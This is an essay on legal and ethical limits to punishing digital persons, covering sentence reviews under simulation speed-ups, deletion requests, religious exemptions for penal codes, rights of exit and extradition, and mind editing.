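A community could try to avoid the *Vinter* rule by giving fixed terms, since the case was about life sentences. The Court mostly lets states decide the length of other sentences unless they are grossly disproportionate, and it expects to find that only on "rare and unique occasions". A prisoner with a term of 10,000 years has a release date, and one who never ages could live to see it. But 10,000 years is about twice as long as writing has existed, and nothing he does can shorten his term. The Court's argument for reviews applies to him as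 much as to someone with a life sentence, so the right to a review should depend on how long a person has served.

The clock raises a separate problem, as these figures show:

| Speed-up | Subjective time in 25 clock years | Clock time for 25 subjective years | Clock time for 3 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 days | 25,000 years | 3,000 years |
| 1 | 25 years | 25 years | 3 years |
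| 1,000 | 25,000 years | 9 days | 26 hours |
| 1 million | 25 million years | 13 minutes | 95 seconds |

A review after 25 clock years is useless to a prisoner who has by then lived through 25 million. If the reviewers counted subjective years instead, they would have 13 minutes to prepare. Should they then take a week over the hearing, he would wait more than 19,000 years for the result. A version of the test for digital persons might therefore read:

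1. Nobody may serve more than 25 years, subjective or clock, without a review, whatever the length of the sentence. Further reviews follow at least every three years by either measure.
2. The computer pauses the prisoner when a review falls due, and runs him again as a prisoner only if the reviewers find that his detention still serves a legitimate purpose.
3. The reviewers can order his release, and he knows from the first day what would persuade them to.
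4. The jailer may not prevent him from changing, and years that he no longer remembers still count.

A paused prisoner doesn't experience the wait for his hearing. But a community could pause him and never hold it, so the reviewers would also need a deadline in clock time. A prisoner running at a thousandth of normal speed would have lived only nine days by his first review. That is too early to judge whether he has reformed, but the reviewers could at least ask why anyone was running him so slowly.

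Under these rules, a sentence of 10,000 years would involve 3,325 reviews. Without them, the sentence would finish in less than four days at a million times normal speed. If each hearing took one day outside the simulation, the sentence would last more than nine years, which would give outsiders time to notice it.

The review exists because prisoners change, and a mind copied from a human would presumably change about as much in 25 subjective years as a human does. That is a reason not to make people who live for thousands of years wait proportionately longer, though a community might argue for this because 25 years is about a third of a human life. Minds with a different psychology might need a different interval. The German judges said their understanding of dignity rested on current knowledge and was "not valid indefinitely".

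Having no natural lifespan also improves a prisoner's chances if the reviews are genuine. Suppose that each one gives a 1% chance of release. A human who goes to prison at 30 and dies at 80 will have nine reviews, with a total chance of

1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%.

An ageless prisoner would have 325 reviews before the end of the thousandth year, with a 96% chance of release by then. The calculation assumes that each review is a fresh decision. If the reviewers always refuse because the crime was terrible, more reviews won't help, since the crime can't change. In the 1986 case the German court warned against giving the gravity of the crime too much weight compared with the prisoner's personality and age.

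Detention on the ground of danger is harder to deal with. Humans usually become less violent as they grow old, but an ageless murderer might be as dangerous after a million years as on the day of his arrest. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2006* (2006) allows a dangerous prisoner to be detained beyond the time that guilt requires, but only if the detention is strictly proportionate. That requirement could be quite demanding for a digital person. Once he has served his punishment and only the danger remains, a community could let him live in a comfortable simulated town with willing company and no way of reaching potential victims.

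### Longer life and the choice of deletion

A very long life in prison might be a benefit, since many condemned prisoners would rather live in prison than die. The Uehiro Centre's *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment* considers whether refusing prisoners life extension would be like denying them medical treatment. The answer may depend on how long other people live once the technology exists, and on whether criminals forfeit a right to it. Giving a digital prisoner a human lifespan would in effect be a delayed death sentence, so a community can't solve the problem of endless detention that way.

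But a prisoner who prefers prison to death may still want to leave, and keeping him alive does not give a community a reason to keep him locked up.

Luke Davies argued on Practical Ethics that stretching a life sentence to several human lifetimes would make the prisoner's life no longer worth living, and predicted more suicides. Anders Sandberg replied that people adapt and find hope even in minor things. The German figures from 1977 partly fit Sandberg's view. Of 1,915 people who received life sentences between 1945 and 1975, 38 (2%) killed themselves. But most of the others could expect a pardon, and those who received one had served about 20 years on average, so the figures are weak evidence about people with no prospect of release.

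Some prisoners would probably prefer deletion, and the case for letting them choose it is strong. Supporters of the death penalty used to argue that life imprisonment was crueller, saying "Better a terrible end than unending terror". A digital prisoner can't count on dying eventually, as a human one can, so the jailer would need a very good reason to refuse him the only way to end his imprisonment.

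The main danger is that a community would deliberately make prison so miserable that inmates asked for deletion, using the choice as a hidden death penalty. Even without malice, a request may result from neglect. In 2014 the Belgian authorities agreed to euthanasia for Frank Van Den Bleeken, a rapist and murderer who had spent about thirty years in confinement and said his mental suffering was unbearable. His doctors withdrew in January 2015, and the government arranged to move him to a psychiatric unit where he could get treatment. Before allowing deletion, a keeper could reasonably require an outside inspection of the prison and a wish to be deleted that lasts for several subjective years.

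The community could also offer the prisoner a long pause before deletion. A stored mind that isn't running feels nothing, and the community could revive him if a court found him innocent or the law changed. Deletion rules out revival only if it includes his backups. Otherwise, the jailer could restart him against his will. If several instances are serving the sentence, each should decide only for itself, because one may want to die while another still hopes to get out.

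Offering deletion would not satisfy the right to hope. The Strasbourg judges did not accept that letting a dying man go home counted as release, and deletion gives a prisoner even less. A community could offer both deletion and review, but it would still owe the review to every prisoner who wanted to go on living.

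## Does religious liberty protect a community's penal code?

A religious community could accept that secular courts should not torture prisoners or deny them hope and still ask for an exemption. It might argue that its penal code is part of its religion, and that a framework keeper who lets people live by their faith must also let them carry out its commands. Courts have heard similar claims for almost 150 years and have usually begun by distinguishing belief from conduct.

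### Belief and practice

George Reynolds, a Mormon in the Utah Territory, took a second wife and argued at his trial for bigamy that his religion called for it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879). It reasoned that laws govern actions, so a government may interfere with religious practices but not with religious belief. The Court thought nobody would seriously deny that a government could prevent a human sacrifice, for example. It added that an exemption would mean acquitting believers and convicting everyone else for the same act. FIRE's *Reynolds v. United States*, a summary by an American free-speech group, quotes the Court's fear that every citizen would "become a law unto himself".

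If the keeper exempted religious communities from a cap, their prisoners would bear this inequality, because how much they could be made to suffer would depend on what their jailers believed.

*Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940) drew the distinction more sharply, holding that the freedom to believe is absolute but the freedom to act can't be. The Cantwells, a family of Jehovah's Witnesses who had asked strangers for donations without a licence, still won their case, so the Constitution evidently protects some religious practices too. The Court objected to the licensing law because it let an official decide which causes were truly religious. A keeper that exempted only religious penal codes would also need someone to decide which codes were truly religious.

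The distinction doesn't settle which practices a government may limit. *Reynolds* gave governments broad power to limit them. In a passage reproduced by the National Constitution Center, the Court suggested that a government could also stop a widow from burning herself on her husband's funeral pyre, though only she would die. A cap on punishment needs only the much narrower principle that nobody's religious freedom includes a right to inflict grave harm on an unwilling person. Everyone in the framework has the same freedom of conscience, which would be worth very little if believers could use other people in their worship against their will.

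### Two tests for an exemption

From 1963 the Supreme Court required a government to show a compelling interest before it restricted a religious practice. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith (1990)*, the Court replaced that test with a neutral-rule test in a case about two men who lost their unemployment benefits for using peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a religious ceremony. According to the official summary in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, believers must obey a law that happens to forbid something their religion requires, provided that the law isn't aimed at religion and is otherwise constitutional.

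Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, warned that a society which weighed every religious objection against its laws "would be courting anarchy", and that the danger would grow as its beliefs became more diverse. The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Forsake Antonin Scalia’s Warning?* also quotes him admitting that less common practices would be at a disadvantage, because believers would depend on politicians to accommodate them. Both points apply strongly to a framework of many communities, because their beliefs would be as diverse as any society's have ever been and a small faith might have no legislature to turn to.

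Congress restored the older test in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. Under the Act, a government may substantially burden religious exercise only to serve a compelling interest, and only by the least restrictive means. Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* notes that the Supreme Court struck down one version of the law in 1997. After that ruling, the law still bound the federal government but not the states. In 2006 the Court unanimously let a small church keep using a hallucinogenic tea in its services, because the government had shown no compelling interest in stopping that particular church.

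Suppose that the keeper caps prison terms at 20 years and forbids painful punishments. Communities might make these requests:

| Request | Neutral-rule test | Compelling-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| A hell without end for apostates | Refused | Refused, since only a ban prevents the suffering |
| 30 years for murder, as scripture prescribes | Refused | Uncertain, since the keeper must show why the last ten years matter so much |
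| A model of hell with unfeeling characters, if the keeper bans all simulated torture to make inspection easier | Refused | Granted, if inspectors can confirm that the characters feel nothing |
| Pain that a penitent requests for himself, if the keeper bans that too | Refused | Uncertain, since he may not be free to refuse |

The neutral-rule test and the compelling-interest test both rule out a simulated hell. The compelling-interest test is fairer to harmless practices that a broad rule prohibits by accident, but it would weaken the cap on punishment, because a community could always ask to go slightly over the limit. A keeper could reasonably use the neutral-rule test for anything done to a person against his will and the compelling-interest test for everything else.

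To count as neutral, the cap would have to be defined by suffering and time, not religion. A rule against "hells" that left equally painful secular prisons alone would fail. Exceptions could cause a similar problem. Catholic preschools in Colorado want public money without having to accept the children of same-sex couples. They argue that the state's rule isn't general because the state has granted exemptions for other reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Colorado Catholic Preschool Funding Fight*. The Supreme Court took the case in April 2026 but declined to reconsider *Smith*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026).

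If the schools are right, a keeper that allowed 25 years in a comfortable simulated town would encourage religious communities to demand exceptions too. The keeper could answer that the town serves the cap's purpose because the prisoner prefers it, and that a simulated hell would defeat that purpose.

At the argument in November 2026, most of the justices seemed inclined to favour the schools. *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?* (Walsh, 2026) quotes Justice Samuel Alito's remark that there was little evidence of same-sex couples being unable to find another preschool. So even a judge sympathetic to religious exemptions gave weight to whether the people affected could go elsewhere, which a prisoner in a simulated hell can't do.

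### The apostate's own religious freedom

Governments must meet a stricter test under international law than under *Smith*. Article 18(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to limit the practice of religion only by law, and only where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others. Article 9(2) of the European Convention has a similar list and requires any limit to be "necessary in a democratic society". Under both treaties, the state must justify a limit even if that limit applies to everyone.

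The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) interprets Article 18(3) strictly. National security is not a permissible ground for limiting religious practice, because the article doesn't mention it, and a limit that protects morals must not rest on the principles of a single tradition alone. A keeper should therefore defend its cap by appealing to the prisoner's rights, since an appeal to one culture's horror of cruelty would break the rule about morals.

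The Committee's most important point for the apostasy case is that the freedom to have a religion includes the freedom to replace it or to become an atheist. Article 18 permits no limit on that freedom, even in an emergency, and forbids using force or penal sanctions to make people keep their faith. The community is asking to punish someone's choice of belief as part of practising its religion, and the law may limit religious practice. The apostate therefore has the stronger claim to religious liberty. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on religious freedom, said that the right "protects individuals and not religions as such" (UN News' *Use of religious beliefs to justify rights violations must be outlawed*). The offender in the murder case has to rely on the ban on torture instead, because the court isn't punishing him for his beliefs.

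The Committee also holds that nobody may compel a person to reveal his thoughts or his religion. A community that ran its members' minds on its own computers could search them for signs of lost faith. Such a search would violate the apostate's freedom before any trial began. A keeper's inspectors would have to follow the same rule, looking for suffering without reporting what anyone believes.

Some states have tried to leave room for religious penalties. Mauritania accepts Article 18 only where it fits the government's interpretation of sharia, or Islamic law. The campaign group Humanists UK argues that this still doesn't permit execution for apostasy, because Mauritania is bound by another article that limits the death penalty to the most serious crimes. Similarly, a community could reject the keeper's view of religious freedom and still be bound by the keeper's cap. The ban on torture is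 especially hard to escape because it is a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override, according to *HRC58 side event*, a notice from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Malaysia has the closest thing to a working cap on religious penalties. Jubilee Campaign (2024), a Christian advocacy group, reports that the states of Kelantan and Terengganu make apostasy a capital offence, but the laws are unenforced because the attorney general has said that nobody can enforce them without a constitutional amendment. An unenforced law may still frighten people. Jubilee Campaign has told the UN that such laws encourage torture and extrajudicial killings, according to New Kerala's *UNHRC urged to act against apostasy and blasphemy executions* (2026). If a threatened penalty can coerce belief, the keeper has more reason to object to an unused apostasy law than to an unused penalty for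 murder.

### The Refah case

The European Court of Human Rights considered a programme of religious law in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved Refah, then the largest party in parliament, in 1998 for undermining secularism. Refah's leader, the former prime minister Necmettin Erbakan, had proposed that citizens choose their own legal system "within a framework of general principles", and called this choice part of religious freedom. The proposal closely resembles Nozick's framework. Erbakan modelled it on an agreement from the early years of Islam that let Jewish and polytheist communities in Medina live by their own laws.

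All seventeen judges upheld the dissolution. They held that a state must guarantee everyone's rights, which nobody can waive, and can't leave people to the fixed rules of their religion. They also said that having different laws for different believers would be discriminatory. They called sharia "stable and invariable" and incompatible with democracy, citing its criminal law as one of the main reasons.

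The judgment is weaker evidence about religious punishment than this suggests. The Court was considering a policy of applying some of sharia's private law, on matters such as marriage and inheritance, so the judges never examined a particular penalty. They also relied heavily on speeches and on the party's chances of governing alone. Moe (2003), in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, criticises the Court for treating the views of a fundamentalist minority as Muslim thought in general. He thinks it might have built a narrow case on party members' threats of violence, without ruling on sharia. Judge Anatoly Kovler agreed with the result but found parts of the reasoning "unmodulated", and he regretted that the Court hadn't looked more closely at legal pluralism, which many countries allow in family matters.

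Moe's criticism seems right. A keeper should judge penalties one at a time. If it banned religious law as such, it would punish one community, whose religious courts only handle divorces, for what another community does to apostates. It also couldn't adopt the Court's objection to different laws for different believers, because that would rule out the whole framework. But the judges' first reason still applies. If people are to live under many legal systems, somebody has to guarantee the rights that none of those systems may take away.

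### From believing in hell to running one

A community could believe that apostates deserve hell, preach that belief, depict hell or run a simulated one. The keeper has no authority over belief, so no inspector may punish a person for thinking that apostates deserve endless pain, or even for hoping that God inflicts it.

Preaching is a practice, so the keeper may limit it, but only for a strong reason. A sermon warning that God will judge apostates harms nobody enough to justify a ban. The Committee does not protect advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. That exclusion would clearly cover a preacher who urged his listeners to capture a particular apostate and torment a copy of her.

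Christians have painted the torments of the damned for centuries, and a community could depict them in a simulation. If the characters feel nothing, the simulation is a moving picture, which believers might use to teach or to frighten themselves into virtue. But someone must check that the characters feel nothing, and this may be impossible if they behave realistically enough. A community could also threaten an apostate by showing her own likeness burning, as a warning of what will happen if she doesn't return. The keeper could forbid such threats and still allow the simulation.

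Religious liberty no longer protects a simulation once it contains a mind that suffers against its will, even if believers created that mind for the purpose and it has never lived anywhere else. This limit takes relatively little from the community, because its members can still believe, preach and depict everything they did before. They lose only the suffering, and if they say that the suffering is the whole point, they concede that their worship requires an unwilling victim.

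Only some consequences of leaving a religion count as punishment. Humanists UK (2025) told the UN Human Rights Council about apostates whose families and communities shunned them, and who lost their homes, jobs or custody of their children. It argued that states have a duty to prevent coercion by private groups. Believers must be free to end a friendship with someone who has left the faith, but taking her children or her home is more like a penalty. The keeper would have to decide how much of such treatment the floor allows.

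### Is the line itself Protestant?

The distinction between belief and practice may seem natural to a secular judge only because of the history behind it. Winnifred Fallers Sullivan argued in *The Impossibility of Religious Freedom* (2005) that modern law has a broadly Protestant idea of religion as private, voluntary and believed. This idea suits people who think faith saves them, but it is less suited to people whose religion consists largely of rules, rituals and shared institutions. The judges in *Refah* described religious freedom as primarily a matter of individual conscience, which the second group would dispute.

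For some believers, applying religious law is itself worship. One Refah member of parliament told his followers that making power Islamic comes before prayer, and that God would ask them why they had not worked for an Islamic state. Someone who believes this can't treat a cap on punishment as a minor regulation, because he thinks the keeper is making him disobey God.

These objections show that a cap would place a real burden on religion, and a keeper should admit that. But they don't show that the community should get its exemption. The argument from harm to an unwilling person rests on the difference between what believers do with their own lives and what they do to somebody else's, so it doesn't depend on belief being the core of religion. Human sacrifice is plainly worship, perhaps the most solemn kind, yet its importance to the priest gives him no right to a victim.

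A believer may answer that apostates harm others too, by tempting them towards damnation or bringing God's anger on everyone. At most, this would justify keeping the apostate away from the faithful, not hurting her. Nobody outside the faith can check the alleged harm, whereas an inspector could examine her suffering directly. The community also can't claim to be saving her soul, because an endless hell leaves her no time afterwards to be saved.

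### Religious reasons for restraint

A community that rejects all of this may still be persuaded by its own tradition. Islam, for example, holds that final judgment belongs to God, and it also has a teaching that bears directly on simulated hells. In a report in al-Bukhari's collection of the Prophet's sayings, Ali, the fourth caliph, burned some people who had abandoned Islam. Ibn Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, objected that Muhammad had forbidden people to punish with God's punishment, meaning fire. The same prohibition seems to cover simulated hellfire. But the report might permit deleting digital persons, since Ibn Abbas added that he would have killed the apostates instead, and classical jurists generally did prescribe death for apostasy, at least for men.

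Other Muslim arguments are broader. The Qur'an says that there is no compulsion in religion (2:256), and many modern scholars stress that it sets no earthly penalty for apostasy. According to tradition, the caliph Umar suspended amputation for theft during a famine. Jurists also taught that judges should avoid the fixed penalties wherever there is doubt. In 2005 the Swiss scholar Tariq Ramadan called for a moratorium on stoning, corporal punishment and execution in the Muslim world, but several prominent scholars rejected it. A moratorium could suit a community that feels unable to repeal a divine law, because it suspends the penalty without denying that God revealed the law.

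Some of this restraint has depended on the difficulty of proof. The Qur'an requires four witnesses to a charge of adultery (24:4), so few accusers could succeed. A court that could search a digital person's memory would hardly need witnesses. A community that wanted to preserve the mercy in the old rule would have to exclude evidence from such searches.

Christians can cite Paul's instruction to leave vengeance to God (Romans 12:19) and the parable in which a farmer lets weeds grow among the wheat until the harvest because his servants might pull up the wheat too (Matthew 13). Augustine believed in an endless hell, but when members of a rival Christian movement killed one of his fellow clergy and maimed another, he asked the Roman official not to inflict the same injuries on the offenders. But Augustine also came to support penalties short of death for heretics, and Aquinas defended executing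 them. Many churches have since changed their position. In 2025 the World Evangelical Alliance asked the UN Human Rights Council to guarantee an absolute ban on coercing people who change their religion, according to *WEA calls on States to guarantee the prohibition of coercion*.

The keeper would be badly placed to make any of these arguments. If it told a community which reading of scripture was correct, it would take sides in a religious dispute, and believers would have good reason to resent it. It could do more good by protecting the community's own dissenting scholars, who would risk being tried as apostates themselves.

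## Could offenders leave, and must others send them back?

A scholar who feared a trial for apostasy could leave the community before the trial began. Some liberals think the freedom to leave protects members well enough that a community may be as harsh as it likes.

### The archipelago

Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society, which he compares to a sea with many islands. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that this society is liberal because people can found islands and move between them, even if life on some islands is illiberal. An association sets its own rules, and members who won't follow them leave or face expulsion. Most liberals agree that free association and exit are necessary, but Norton finds Kukathas unusual in thinking them sufficient.

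The American political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised this kind of view in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In some communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up finding any other life unthinkable. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience, but they think a right to leave unhindered is not enough unless people also have the means to go. The problem could be worse for digital persons, because a community that designed its members' minds could leave out the wish to go, or give them no connection to any outside computer.

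People who leave also need somewhere to go. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how private groups, just by choosing whom they associate with, can together produce something like apartheid that some people cannot in practice escape. If every neighbouring community refused to admit apostates, their right to leave would be worthless. The framework keeper would therefore have to run a refuge of last resort, which might cost little for people who need only computing power.

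### Why prisoners are the hardest case

Any workable right to leave needs an exception for offenders, since a prisoner is by definition not free to go. If convicts could leave, no sentence could be worse for them than exile, because they would choose exile over anything they minded more. A community could still fine members who wanted to stay, but it couldn't hold a murderer who was willing to move, and its neighbours would have to take him in.

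This exception is a serious problem for Kukathas's view. Exit is supposed to make harsh rules tolerable, but the people being punished under the community's harshest rules cannot leave. A severe code might still persuade some members to leave before they broke it, though that would not help those who stayed and were wrongly convicted.

Communities could also abuse the exception. One that wanted to keep its members could bring false theft charges against anyone who tried to leave. In the apostasy case, it wouldn't need a pretext, because the offence is leaving the faith, and people who can be imprisoned for leaving have no right to leave. The keeper could let communities detain people only for offences other than leaving, and only for as long as the cap allows. An outside judge could hear any claim that a charge was a pretext.

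### Agreeing to the code

The community might answer that the offender accepted its penal code when he joined. Suppose he converted as a well-informed adult, lived under the code for decades, and was safer because it deterred others from killing him. If he then commits a murder, he can hardly complain that the penalty is a surprise. This is a good argument for holding him to an ordinary prison term.

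The case for holding someone to her agreement is much weaker when the punishment is an endless hell. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, thought that the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave. He reasoned that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, which gives us no reason to enforce a choice that ends their freedom for good. Nozick disagreed, but even someone who sides with him might hesitate to hold the apostate to her promise never to change her mind about religion, since she couldn't have known what she would believe in 600 years.

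Digital lives could be long enough for people to change greatly, which raises a further doubt about holding them to agreements they once signed. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he later begs her to. When he does beg her in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise. A community could say that it owes the same loyalty to the convert who signed its code. But if the prisoner has changed so much that he can't cancel the convert's agreement, it is hard to see why it binds him, since the convert would have been signing for somebody else.

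Some members, such as digital persons the community created, never signed its code, and others signed a milder code that a later legislature replaced. The keeper could require all adults to renew their consent every 25 subjective years, with a real opportunity to leave instead. They would have to renew it before any arrest, because a prisoner in pain will sign almost anything. Even then, consent wouldn't permit torture if, as the European Court of Human Rights holds, nobody can give up the right not to be tortured.

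### The law of return

If the murderer escapes to another community before his arrest and his own community demands him back, the leading precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Soering case* (1989). Jens Soering, a German, had admitted that at eighteen he took part in killing his girlfriend's parents in Virginia. Britain arrested him and agreed to extradite him. Prisoners on Virginia's death row waited an average of six to eight years for execution, in very harsh conditions.

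Britain argued that it could not be responsible for what happened in an American prison. The Court agreed that the European Convention didn't bind Virginia, but held that Britain would itself be liable for sending him there. It ruled that a state may not hand anyone over if there are substantial grounds for believing that he faces a real risk of torture or of inhuman or degrading treatment, "however heinous the crime allegedly committed". By this reasoning, a refuge that returned the murderer would share responsibility for his thousand years of pain, even if it had no say in how the other community ran its prisons.

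The rule also protects dangerous people. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), Britain wanted to deport a Sikh separatist to India as a threat to national security. The European Court of Human Rights held that his activities, however dangerous, could not be a consideration. Britain challenged the rule again by intervening in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), where Italy wanted to deport a man to Tunisia. It proposed that courts weigh the risk to the man against the danger he posed, and require stronger evidence of the risk if he was dangerous. The Court called the balancing argument "misconceived", because being dangerous doesn't make a person less likely to be tortured.

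That is true, but it doesn't prove that the threat should count for nothing, because two independent facts can both matter to a decision. The Court's real reason is that the ban on torture is absolute. A state that may not torture a dangerous man can't get around the ban by sending him to someone who will.

Extradition to life imprisonment is a less settled matter. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sanchez-Sanchez v. the United Kingdom* (2022) concerned a Mexican man whom the United States accused of jointly leading a drug-trafficking organisation. The Court now uses a test in two stages:

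1. The suspect must show a real risk that a court will sentence him to life without parole if it convicts him.
2. If he does, the sending state must check that the other country has some way of reviewing the sentence in light of his rehabilitation or other personal circumstances.

Sanchez-Sanchez failed at the first stage, partly because American federal courts had imposed life sentences in fewer than one in 300 drug-trafficking cases in 2013. The second stage omits the procedural safeguards that the Court requires within Europe, such as telling a prisoner at the start of his sentence what he must do to earn release. The judges reasoned that a European prisoner who wins his case stays in prison until his government arranges a review, while a suspect who defeats extradition may never stand trial. They insisted that the ban remained absolute. Verfassungsblog (2022), a forum for constitutional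 lawyers, published the objection that the distinction was casuistry and undermined the ban.

The objection has some force, since a review means little to a prisoner who doesn't know what would persuade the reviewers. But the Court was dealing with a country outside its treaty. A keeper's rules would bind both the refuge and the community asking for the fugitive, so the keeper could insist on the full right to hope before anyone was sent back.

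The keeper should also apply the test to very long fixed terms, since those prisoners need reviews as much as people with life sentences do. In *Case of Bijan Balahan v. Sweden* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied the same test to a man who feared serving at least 61 years before he could seek parole, and found no real risk that he would. A grossly disproportionate term can also bar extradition, according to a judgment quoted in the blog post *Nasty judgment from European Court* (2012).

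### Promises of good treatment

A government that wants a fugitive back can promise not to mistreat him. In Soering's case, the Virginia prosecutor promised only to tell the sentencing judge that Britain opposed the death penalty. He intended to seek that penalty himself, so the Court was not persuaded. India gave assurances about Chahal in good faith, but the judges doubted that it could control its police.

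Jordan signed an agreement with Britain about the radical preacher Abu Qatada and promised to let a local organisation visit him in prison. The European Court of Human Rights (2012) accepted that this would protect him from torture, but still barred his deportation because Jordan might try him using evidence obtained by torture.

Human-rights groups had argued against relying on such promises at all. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* sets out their reasons. They argued that torturers work in secret and that victims may be too afraid to speak. If monitors visit only one prisoner, everyone knows who complained. The groups added that local monitors often lack independence and that neither government wants to discover a breach.

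Abu Qatada's lawyers also argued that a promise not to do something lawful, such as executing a prisoner, deserves more trust than a promise not to do something illegal, such as torturing him. By that reasoning, a promise not to inflict pain would be more trustworthy from a community that openly prescribes it than from one that denies using it, because the first community would be giving up a penalty in its own code. But if its members believe God commands the penalty, they may think keeping the promise is a sin.

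Digital prisons make cheating easier, since a jailer could show inspectors a contented prisoner while tormenting a copy of him elsewhere. The keeper could avoid this by holding the prisoner on its own computers and letting the community's officials visit him there.

### Refugees and fugitives

Asylum is a separate protection. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their country with a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Fleeing trial for an ordinary crime does not by itself make someone a refugee. An excessive penalty can amount to persecution, but it must still be connected to one of the listed grounds. If a community sentenced every murderer to 1,000 years of pain, the sentence would be monstrous but not religious persecution. It would become religious persecution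 if the community gave believers ten years and unbelievers 1,000.

The Convention also excludes anyone whom there are serious reasons to suspect of a serious non-political crime committed before arriving in the refuge. Its ban on return has a further exception for refugees who endanger the host country. The European Court's rule has neither limit. It doesn't entitle anyone to asylum, and merely forbids the state to send a person to a place where he would face prohibited treatment. The murderer and the apostate would therefore fare as follows:

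| Fugitive and penalty at home | Asylum? | Does the ban on ill-treatment prevent return? | What the refuge should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostate: hell without end | Yes | Yes | Let her stay |
| Apostate: a small fine | Uncertain | No | Let her stay, since leaving a faith is no crime there |
| Murderer: 1,000 years of pain | No | Yes | Put him on trial |
| Murderer: 20 years in a decent prison | No | No | Send him back |

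The second row relies on double criminality, a common rule in extradition law that a state surrenders people only for acts that are also crimes under its own law.

### Trial in the refuge

The absolute rule puts the burden of harbouring dangerous people on the refuge, and governments resent it. In May 2026, the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 member states adopted a declaration on migration and the European Convention. The declaration acknowledges that being unable to expel or extradite serious offenders can cause significant challenges, according to eucrim, a publication on European criminal law. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court* reports that the declaration encourages the Strasbourg judges to follow the governments' views but doesn't bind them. UN experts (2026) criticised it as an attempt to narrow the Convention's protection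 of migrants.

A better answer to impunity is a duty to extradite or prosecute. Under the UN Convention against Torture, a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had breached this duty in the case of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living there. A special court in Senegal convicted him four years later. Existing treaties apply the duty only to certain crimes, so the keeper would have to extend it to murder. The judges in *Soering* favoured a similar solution, noting that a trial in Germany would avoid both impunity and death row.

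If refuges set their own sentences, murderers would flee to the most lenient one. The keeper could prevent this with a simple rule:

sentence in the refuge = the home sentence or the cap, whichever is less.

Under a 20-year cap, a murderer facing 1,000 years at home would serve 20, and one facing 12 would serve 12. Running away would spare offenders only the years above the cap, which the home community was already forbidden to impose.

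The victim's family might still object to strangers judging the case. A community could respond by sending its own judges, as Scotland did in 2000, when a Scottish court sat in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing. A community might also refuse to hand over evidence because it prefers no trial to a mild sentence. The refuge might then have to release the suspect. This is the worst result of the rule, but a legal system that requires proof already accepts that some guilty people go free.

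### Leaving a copy behind

A digital person who leaves by sending a file may leave an instance behind. Suppose the apostate transmits herself to a refuge while her jailer keeps the original running. The original is still imprisoned, regardless of which instance counts as the same person as before. If she runs fast enough, she could live through many more years in the cell before the transmission finishes.

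A right to leave must therefore cover the instance that asks to go. Its community should pause it before sending the file, wait until the refuge confirms that the copy works, and then delete the original without running it again. Without the pause, the original would gain experiences that the copy lacked, and deleting it might then be killing somebody. If several instances already live in the community, each should choose for itself whether to go.

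The murderer could transmit a copy of themselves to each of ten refuges. The keeper would then need to assign the case to a single court. Otherwise ten judges, unaware of one another, might each impose a full sentence for the same killing.

Backups are even more dangerous, because a community that keeps one of every member could threaten that if anyone leaves, it will run her backup in the simulated hell. It could do this even with a backup saved before she lost her faith, which wouldn't share her supposed offence. Chahal told the Strasbourg judges that police in Punjab had detained and mistreated some of his relatives because of their connection to him. A backup would be a more effective hostage than a relative, because the apostate might think of its suffering as her own and the community could make as many copies as it wanted.

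The law of return can't protect these hostages, because it only limits whom a refuge may send back, and the backups never reached the refuge. The refuge could turn the apostate away to save her backup, but then any community could stop its members leaving by threatening their backups. The keeper could instead let members encrypt their backups with keys they take with them, though a community might have secretly made an unencrypted copy. Only inspectors inside the community could look for one, and they would need a rule that protects people who never got out.

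## Could editing an offender's mind replace punishment?

A refuge that takes in a murderer has to confine him at its own expense and risk. If editing his mind could ensure that he never killed again, neither the refuge nor his home community would need to imprison him. Doctors already attempt something similar with drugs, but they can make only small changes.

A neurointervention is anything that acts directly on the brain by physical, chemical or biological means. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* mentions two kinds that some criminal justice systems already use: opioid substitutes for addicts and drugs that lower sexual drive. Researchers are also studying drugs and brain stimulation that might make people less impulsive or more empathetic.

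### What the drugs achieve

Some drugs for sexual offenders suppress testosterone, and others are antidepressants that reduce intrusive sexual thoughts. Prisons in England and Wales offer both to volunteers. The UK government's *More sex offenders given chemical suppressants* (2025) announced that a pilot in four prisons would expand to twenty, giving about 6,400 offenders access. Fewer would be suitable, and the Guardian's *Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration* (2026) puts the number of current prisoners whom doctors would consider for the drugs at 3,750.

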